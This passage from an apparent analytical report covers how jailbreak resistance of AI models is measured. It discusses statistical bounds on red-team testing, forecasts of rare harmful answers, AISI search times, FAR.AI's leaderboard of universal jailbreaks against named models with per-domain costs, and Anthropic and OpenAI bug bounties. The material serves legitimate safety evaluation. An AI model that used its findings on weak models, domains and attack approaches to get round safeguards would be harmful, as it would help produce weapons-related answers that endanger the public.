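Fixes generally lower the risk after release, since a patched jailbreak stops working and ten jailbreaks found over time need not all work at once. But when a fix is made during testing before release, the hours already completed don't count as tests of the final version. If the developer changes the safeguards after 800 hours of a 1,000-hour test, only the last 200 hours count, and the bound is 0.015 per hour.

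*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) examines how much testing and fixing improves software. An individual bug survives t tests with probability exp(−Et), where E is the share of tests that trigger it. Some bugs in a large system are easy to trigger and others are very hard. Testing removes the easy ones early and leaves the hard ones, so the failure rate of the whole system falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. This matches the record of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems. Software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

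If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, 1,000 hours of finding and fixing them would provide at best about 1,000 hours of resistance to similar attackers. This estimate relies on an analogy between software bugs and jailbreaks, and one good fix to a classifier could provide more resistance than this.

The most serious problem is jailbreaks that rely on methods the red team never tried. The total jailbreak rate is the sum of the rates for every possible method, and a test that finds no jailbreak puts an upper bound only on the part that comes from methods the team covered. A team that tests only in English learns nothing about other languages, however long it works. Brady and colleagues describe the same problem in software: a debugging team reaches diminishing returns, and then a new tester quickly finds several important bugs. They conclude that a tester's results give "virtually no further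 information" about how the program will perform for customers who use it differently. They recommend having different people test in parallel, since each then finds bugs more often.

### Extrapolating from small tests

The 3/n bound gives every failed attempt the same weight. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, learn more from each failure by measuring how close it came to succeeding. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal 9,999 times may produce a harmful answer the next time. The researchers call a query's chance of producing the harmful answer its elicitation probability, p.

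Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a large number of queries from a much smaller sample. They first convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If the scores have a common type of tail, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line at the high end:

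log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small sample. The worst query out of N should fall near the point where S = 1/N, so they extend the line to that point and convert the score there back into a probability.

Evaluators can predict harmful answers at a larger scale even from a test that produced none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in about 9 million tries (−log p = 16) and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in about 3,000 (−log p = 8). On the fitted line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries, N, grows tenfold, in this case by half. The worst of 10,000 queries should then get a harmful answer about once in 55 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in seven.

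Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

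The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

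These results can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but a factor of 50 is a large error in an estimate of catastrophic risk. The largest deployment in the tests was at most about a thousand times bigger than the sample, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

Adaptive attackers are a bigger difficulty. The straight line holds only if the later queries come from the same source as the sample, as when one program writes all 100,000. A human attacker changes approach after reading each refusal, so the thousandth attempt is not a random draw from the same pool as the first. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, thousands of people may switch to a kind of query the sample did not contain. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and list changes in the mix of queries as a question for later work.

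### Newer methods

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied attackers who automatically repeat an attempt until it works. The share of harmful questions still unanswered after N attempts falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how the chance of success per attempt varies across questions. Because some questions are much easier than others, this is slower than the exponential fall that would occur if every question had the same chance. From 100 attempts per question, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

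They also found that a method with a lower success rate on the first attempt could overtake another within 15 attempts, so a test that allows one try per question may rank attacks in the wrong order. But the forecast needs some successes, because if all 100 attempts fail on every question, the best-fitting curve predicts no risk. The fitted values also apply only to the attack, model and set of questions that produced them.

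In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare harmful answers. They adjust a model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates were similar to those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

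Brute-force tests by Angell and colleagues show how misleading a single try can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a question without trying to trick the model could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The researchers could use 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, but both groups came from the same rewriting process. The method needs the model's parameters, so for a closed-weight model only the developer, or an evaluator with deep access, could use it.

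Outsiders can use the method in Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which needs only a model's answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of all prompts pass a first threshold of severity, and a tenth of prompts like those pass a second, the chance of passing both is 1 in 100. Four such stages reach 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond at extreme length. They did not test for dangerous answers, and their prompts are artificial strings of text. They caution that the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often something will happen in real use.

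*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, gets realistic prompts in the most direct way, by reusing old conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed identifying information and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For that release, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where rates had changed by at least half.

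Because the conversations come from normal traffic, developers learn more from this method about failures in everyday use than about determined attackers. Like the 1,000-hour red team, it can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not catch a failure caused by a new feature absent from the old conversations.

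## The hours and money needed to find a universal jailbreak

When testers find a universal jailbreak, the effort it took is a rough guide to what an attacker would need. AISI measures that effort in hours of expert work, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures it in money spent on queries. They define a universal jailbreak differently, so their results don't convert directly into each other.

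### Expert hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of two leading models released six months apart. In both tests, an expert searched for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI does not name the models, but both came out in 2024 or 2025.

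The expert used an already public attack against the earlier model but had to develop a new one against the later model. This difference accounts for some of the 40-fold increase in time.

Luck may also have affected the search times. In the constant-rate model, finding one jailbreak after seven hours is consistent with an average search time anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours. If each figure comes from one search, the true increase could be much smaller or much larger than 40-fold.

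A real increase is still likely, because AISI's experts have found gaps of a similar size in other comparisons. Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, gives approximate times from his team's work at AISI:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes for other harmful categories | 5 hours for biological misuse |
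| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". He attributes the longer times to developers' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests, for example with separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The comparison within one model supports him, since the model is equally capable whichever question it gets. But investment may not explain the whole gap. AISI notes that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to block without hindering ordinary users, so the same engineering effort may achieve more in biology than elsewhere.

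AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better by comparing models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark it uses to measure general capability. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against capability as the main cause of robustness, but it is not direct evidence for spending on safeguards, because the competition did not measure how much each developer had spent.

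By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a less complete measure of effort when the search is automated, because queries and computing power replace some of the experts' labor.

More recent estimates for the strongest models are longer. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, estimated on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two 40-hour weeks would be about 11 times AISI's seven hours. Gleave was not describing a timed test, and FAR.AI's standard for success may differ from AISI's, but his estimate fits the trend AISI measured. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break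 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is the most detailed public comparison of developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four closed-weight models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

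The researchers first collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine these. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand, choosing blocks that tend to work in practice.

Each attack had to get answers to harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and the other half asked for technical information with few innocent uses. Outside experts reviewed the second half for realism and potential harm.

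Running every attack on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the researchers eliminated weak attacks in stages. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain.

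| Model | Finds in 1,000 random attacks | Finds in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per find in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks the expert designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, although the expert had not tailored them to any model or domain.

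The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more successfully. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to identify which domains most need work. But this correlation comes only from the two models that broke, so it does not show that a model on which random search finds nothing would also withstand experts.

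The counts overstate the number of separate flaws. Many of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 share building blocks, and one fix might stop a large group of them.

Even the weaker models were better protected in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gleave's explanation, according to The Cognitive Revolution, is that developers started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it, and that harmful requests are easier to distinguish from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry.

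Changes between versions of Grok also fit Davies's view that protection follows investment. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so whatever SpaceXAI did to improve its biology safeguards did not carry over.

Timm and colleagues also asked for the same information without a jailbreak, making each request ten times. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful aim.

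In this test without jailbreaks, the two strongest models both scored zero but relied on different layers of protection. Anthropic's systems blocked every request before Claude Fable 5 generated anything. OpenAI's systems blocked more than 80% of the requests in biology and cyber but less than 20% in the other three domains, where GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused most requests.

### How much the zeros show

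In 1,000 random attacks, no universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These are clean tests, so the 3/n bound applies, with n counting attacks instead of hours. With 95% confidence, at most 3 in 1,000 combinations of these building blocks are universal jailbreaks. A pool of 100 million combinations could therefore still contain up to 300,000 that work. At that upper limit, an attacker drawing combinations at random would need about 333 tries on average, compared with about 16 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

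For the 500 expert-guided attacks, the same calculation gives a limit of 6 in 1,000. That limit applies only to attacks this one red-teamer would have designed under the same rules, and a different expert might have had better ideas.

Errors in grading probably made the test harder to pass. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and rejected 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology, they rejected 33% of the successful ones. If that rate held for every attack, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

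The misses cannot be spread so evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed in biology. The graders probably miss more of the borderline answers. The researchers argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is reasonable when the difference is between hundreds of finds and none. But in biology the weaker models also scored zero in the random search, so the result there may partly reflect strict grading.

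The hand-checked sample included no successful jailbreak of a Claude or GPT model, so the researchers could check how often the graders raised false alarms on these models, but not how often they would miss a real success.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These amounts cover only the developers' charges for queries. An attacker would also need something like FAR.AI's software, a set of harmful test questions and a way to grade the answers, and they might have to replace banned accounts.

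Real attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what someone would pay who stops at the first. Roughly:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack tried × attacks tried before a success

This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then has to test each surviving attack on 103 requests to be reasonably sure that it works on three quarters of requests. The estimate also goes up when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because attacks grouped in a few clusters are harder to find at random than the same number of attacks spread evenly.

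The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain. For an attacker who stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, the estimate for the same model and domain is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. A criminal could easily afford either amount, but the ninefold difference shows that the exact figures are not very reliable.

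FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". This overstates the result, because an attack needed to work in only one domain to count towards the $58, and no attack passed the threshold for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, not a measured cost. With no finds, the average cost per find would be infinite, so the researchers instead calculate it by assuming three finds, the highest number still consistent with a test that found none. They give the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a find, so the figure can't be used to tell which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

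FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, and its $14,200 limit for the strongest models is about 245 times $58. Much of this gap depends on how the attacker searches. FAR.AI also considered an attacker who skips the test on eight requests and runs every attack on all 103. Outside biology, this attacker would pay $719 to $954 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The limit for the strongest models stays at $14,200, which is 15 to 20 times the cost for Grok 4.5 and about two to seven times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

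The raw counts also support a smaller gap. Of 1,000 random attacks on Grok 4.5, 63 found a jailbreak. The highest rate consistent with a test that finds none is 3 in 1,000, so jailbreaks are at least 21 times as common in Grok 4.5 as in a model with that result. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

### Known techniques and adaptive attackers

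*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI tests whether a model withstands widely available techniques that other developers already defend against. Passing shows only that a model's safeguards meet this minimum, but failing is strong evidence that they are weak, because the attacks needed neither new research nor much money.

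FAR.AI fixed every prompt in advance, including any follow-up messages, so its main omission is adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left these out because they need a separate search against each model, which would have been too expensive across so many attacks and requests. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. An adaptive attacker could therefore break one of the two strongest models for less than $14,200, since that limit applies only to random searches through FAR.AI's pool.

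Research by Cisco, which sells security products, suggests that adapting attacks can change both success rates and how models rank. Cisco tested 15 closed-weight models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-turn attacks. It rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

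Not every model did worse in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8%. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and roughly half as often with it on. Cisco counted individual successes, not universal jailbreaks, so these percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's, but they suggest that a model's rank on fixed attacks may not hold against a persistent person.

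The AI safety company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch.

FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct, only whether they gave specific, relevant instructions. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Gleave discussed two conflicting results on whether jailbreaking makes answers less accurate. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that it could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92% on maths questions that they had trained it to refuse. Later work by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss of accuracy in newer leading models. AISI's jailbreaks also produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Developers of the most capable models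 therefore probably can't rely on jailbreaks to make answers less accurate.

### From search effort to expected harm

Seven hours is a long search for an expert but would hardly delay a determined attacker. A developer can use Clymer and colleagues' risk model to estimate how much harm such a delay prevents.

In the example below, every number except AISI's two search times is invented for illustration. Suppose 50 novices a year each begin a 200-answer project, which again takes 20 days with an unprotected model. They give up at a steady rate, after 40 days on average. Those who get all 200 answers have a 2% chance of carrying out an attack, and a successful attack causes $10 billion of damage. Expected yearly damage is then:

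50 × exp(−(20 + E)/40) × 0.02 × $10 billion

E is the number of days a novice spends looking for a universal jailbreak, and the exponential term is the share of novices who keep trying that long. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. If a novice takes 50 times as long and works four hours a day, AISI's 10 minutes become about two days, and its seven hours become about 88 days.

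| | No safeguards | Expert needs 10 minutes | Expert needs 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's search time | None | 2 days | 88 days |
| Novices who get all the answers, out of 50 | 30 | 29 | 3.4 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Expected damage per year | $6.1 billion | $5.8 billion | $0.7 billion |

The weaker safeguards achieve almost nothing, because a two-day delay makes few people give up. The stronger ones deter about 27 of the 30 novices who would otherwise have got all the answers, and the other three or so get them 88 days later. Expert search time rises 42-fold between the two models, but expected damage falls about eightfold.

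Some inputs matter much more than others. The next table shows how the $0.7 billion changes when one input is halved or doubled.

| Input | Damage if halved | Damage if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, chance of success or damage per attack | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Novice's search time | $2.0 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Time before a novice gives up | $0.05 billion | $2.6 billion |

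The result changes in proportion to the inputs in the first row. Search time and persistence are in the exponent, so errors in them have much larger effects. A developer can measure how long its own experts take, but persistence depends on people it cannot observe in advance.

The most uncertain part of the search time is how much longer novices take than experts. If they take 10 times as long instead of 50, expected damage is $3.9 billion, and if they take 200 times as long, it is about $1 million. Both results are consistent with the seven hours measured for experts, so measuring expert time more precisely would hardly help. The developer would learn more by having novices attempt the same search.

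Assuming that everyone needs the same search time also makes the safeguards look better than they are. If novices instead have a constant chance of success per hour, some find a jailbreak long before the average of 88 days. In the example, about 31% of novices, or 40/(40 + 88), then find one before giving up, compared with 11% if everyone needs exactly 88 days. Expected damage rises from $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion. Doubling the average search time would reduce expected damage by about 40%, compared with almost 90% if everyone took equally long. Clymer and colleagues' separate curves for each tester can reflect some of these differences.

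In the same example, anyone with suitable software could pay $58 or $278 and lose little time, so the result would be roughly the one in the column for 10 minutes. Clymer and colleagues cap their novice's budget at $30,000, so even $14,200 could be within it. FAR.AI's results are therefore good evidence that some safeguards barely slow an attacker down, but they don't show that the strongest models are too expensive for a novice to break.

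All these calculations assume that each attacker searches alone. Suppose instead that someone publishes a working jailbreak, which a novice can find and apply in a day. While it works, damage accumulates at $5.9 billion a year. If it works for three months and attackers need 88 days to find their own for the rest of the year, expected damage for the year is about $2.0 billion, nearly three times the original figure. Making a new jailbreak twice as hard to find would lower that total only to $1.5 billion, while halving the time the published one works, to six weeks, would lower it to $1.3 billion.

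## What bug bounties and public challenges have found

AISI's search times come from a few experts, but a developer that offers a prize can get hundreds of people to search. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run bug bounties for universal jailbreaks, paying outsiders who find and report them. Anthropic has published how many people took part in its early tests, how long they searched and what they found.

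### How a universal-jailbreak bounty works

In a universal jailbreak bounty, the developer usually writes five to ten harmful questions, and entrants look for one method that gets the model to answer all of them. Anthropic announced its first such bounty in August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, it would pay up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and people applying for an invitation had to show experience of finding jailbreaks.

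The bug bounty described in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) covered safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic already paid invited researchers for flaws in its released models, so the article slightly overstated the bounty's novelty when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

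Anthropic uses a language model to grade entrants' answers. A model without safeguards first answers each question, and the details that recur in its answers become the marking scheme. An entrant's answer passes if it earns at least half the average score of the answers from the model without safeguards. This threshold is low, because a novice with half the details may not be able to work out the rest.

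### The closed bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied for that first bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of them, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The entrants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try again.

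None of the 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, and nine did so for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no entrant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using entrants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is at the cautious end of this range.

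Entrants wasted a lot of these hours. The researchers ran a random tenth of the entrants' queries on a model with no safety training, which gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Many entrants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that even this model no longer gave a harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

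The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Their answers earned points but gave little practical help, so the partial successes probably look more dangerous than they were.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifiers. The system could still send up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but that distinction would not matter to an attacker, and the same bug in a released product would have been a serious vulnerability.

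Anthropic could not have released the prototype anyway, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

### The public demonstration

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a newer version of the classifiers online and invited the public to break it. The demonstration, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran for a week and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on February 5 it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

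Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which needed parts of the answer to the last question as input and substantial changes for some of the other questions. HackerOne, which helped run both tests, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised.

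Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 includes only people who passed the first level, so more people may have tried.

The successful entrants worked far longer than the rest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, all within a single week. That leaves about 3,500 hours for the other 335 people, or roughly ten hours each. Most of them therefore stopped well short of 33 hours.

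Every new question also took more work. Entrants who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth level took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. E(r), Clymer and colleagues' term for the time spent on evasion to get r answers, was therefore still rising late in the search. But only one of the four had a clearly universal jailbreak, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work that jailbreak needed on a new question.

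The passing answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's, earning about 69% as many points across the eight questions. Entrants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the jailbreaks may have been able to get more detailed answers.

### Why the two tests gave different results

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who passed the first level |
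| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry for most of the programme | Automatic grading of repeated attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic had built the prototype classifier to be as robust as possible. It refused 44% of ordinary requests, which left attackers few ways to get past it. Anthropic designed the newer classifiers to be practical, and in its own tests they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

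The rules of the demonstration also made the search easier. Entrants could revise an answer until the grader passed it. Most people in the closed bounty had two attempts, and a real attacker would have no grader. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched what it found.

Crowd size is a weaker explanation. The demonstration had more participants than the closed bounty, but they spent fewer hours in total, averaging about 11 each compared with 26. The larger crowd may still have helped by including someone with a rare talent for jailbreaking.

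The difference could also be luck. If a universal jailbreak turns up on average once every 3,700 hours, the rate in the demonstration, a search of 4,720 hours still has about a 28% chance of finding none.

### Later bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entry was again by invitation, and the bounty closed on May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

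Anthropic's announcement does not give results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably includes them. The paper does not name the May programme, but it covers bounties on four generations of classifiers. The first generation guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the top prizes started at $25,000.

Each bounty had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets passing answers to more than five. In the table, a jailbreak is universal only if it got passing answers to all eight.

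| Classifiers | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average per universal jailbreak |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average per high-risk jailbreak |
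| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk jailbreak |

The production version had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to show this. If it were only as robust as the two-stage version, there would be about a 48% chance of finding at most one such jailbreak in that many queries. Even if it were no more robust than the oldest system, the chance would be about 12%.

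There is stronger evidence that newer classifiers in general are better. Together, the three newer versions had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest system. The attackers also had more help from the two-stage version onwards. Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave entrants the old ones to practise on.

The production version's count of zero comes from an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, well under half the effort of the closed bounty. Such a count may mean little. A large, paid crowd of entrants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This fits AISI's experience of finding a universal jailbreak in every system it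 had tested.

Attacks on the oldest classifiers could also damage the model's answers. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA's science questions using two attacks of the same general kind as those that had worked. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. AISI's jailbreaks reduced accuracy only a little, so the loss seems to depend on the jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage.

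Anthropic has since made its bounty permanent. As of March 2026, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted entrants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and they can submit reports at any time. Anthropic also ran a bounty on Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

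### OpenAI's biology bounties

In mid-2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers with a bounty for universal jailbreaks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Google's programme paid for reports of some kinds of abuse but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security flaws.

OpenAI opened its first bounty in July 2025. Entrants had to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first such prompt and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts.

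| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From July 29, 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From September 16, 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Applications from April 23, 2026, testing until July 27, 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, with no end date | Not given | $50,000 |

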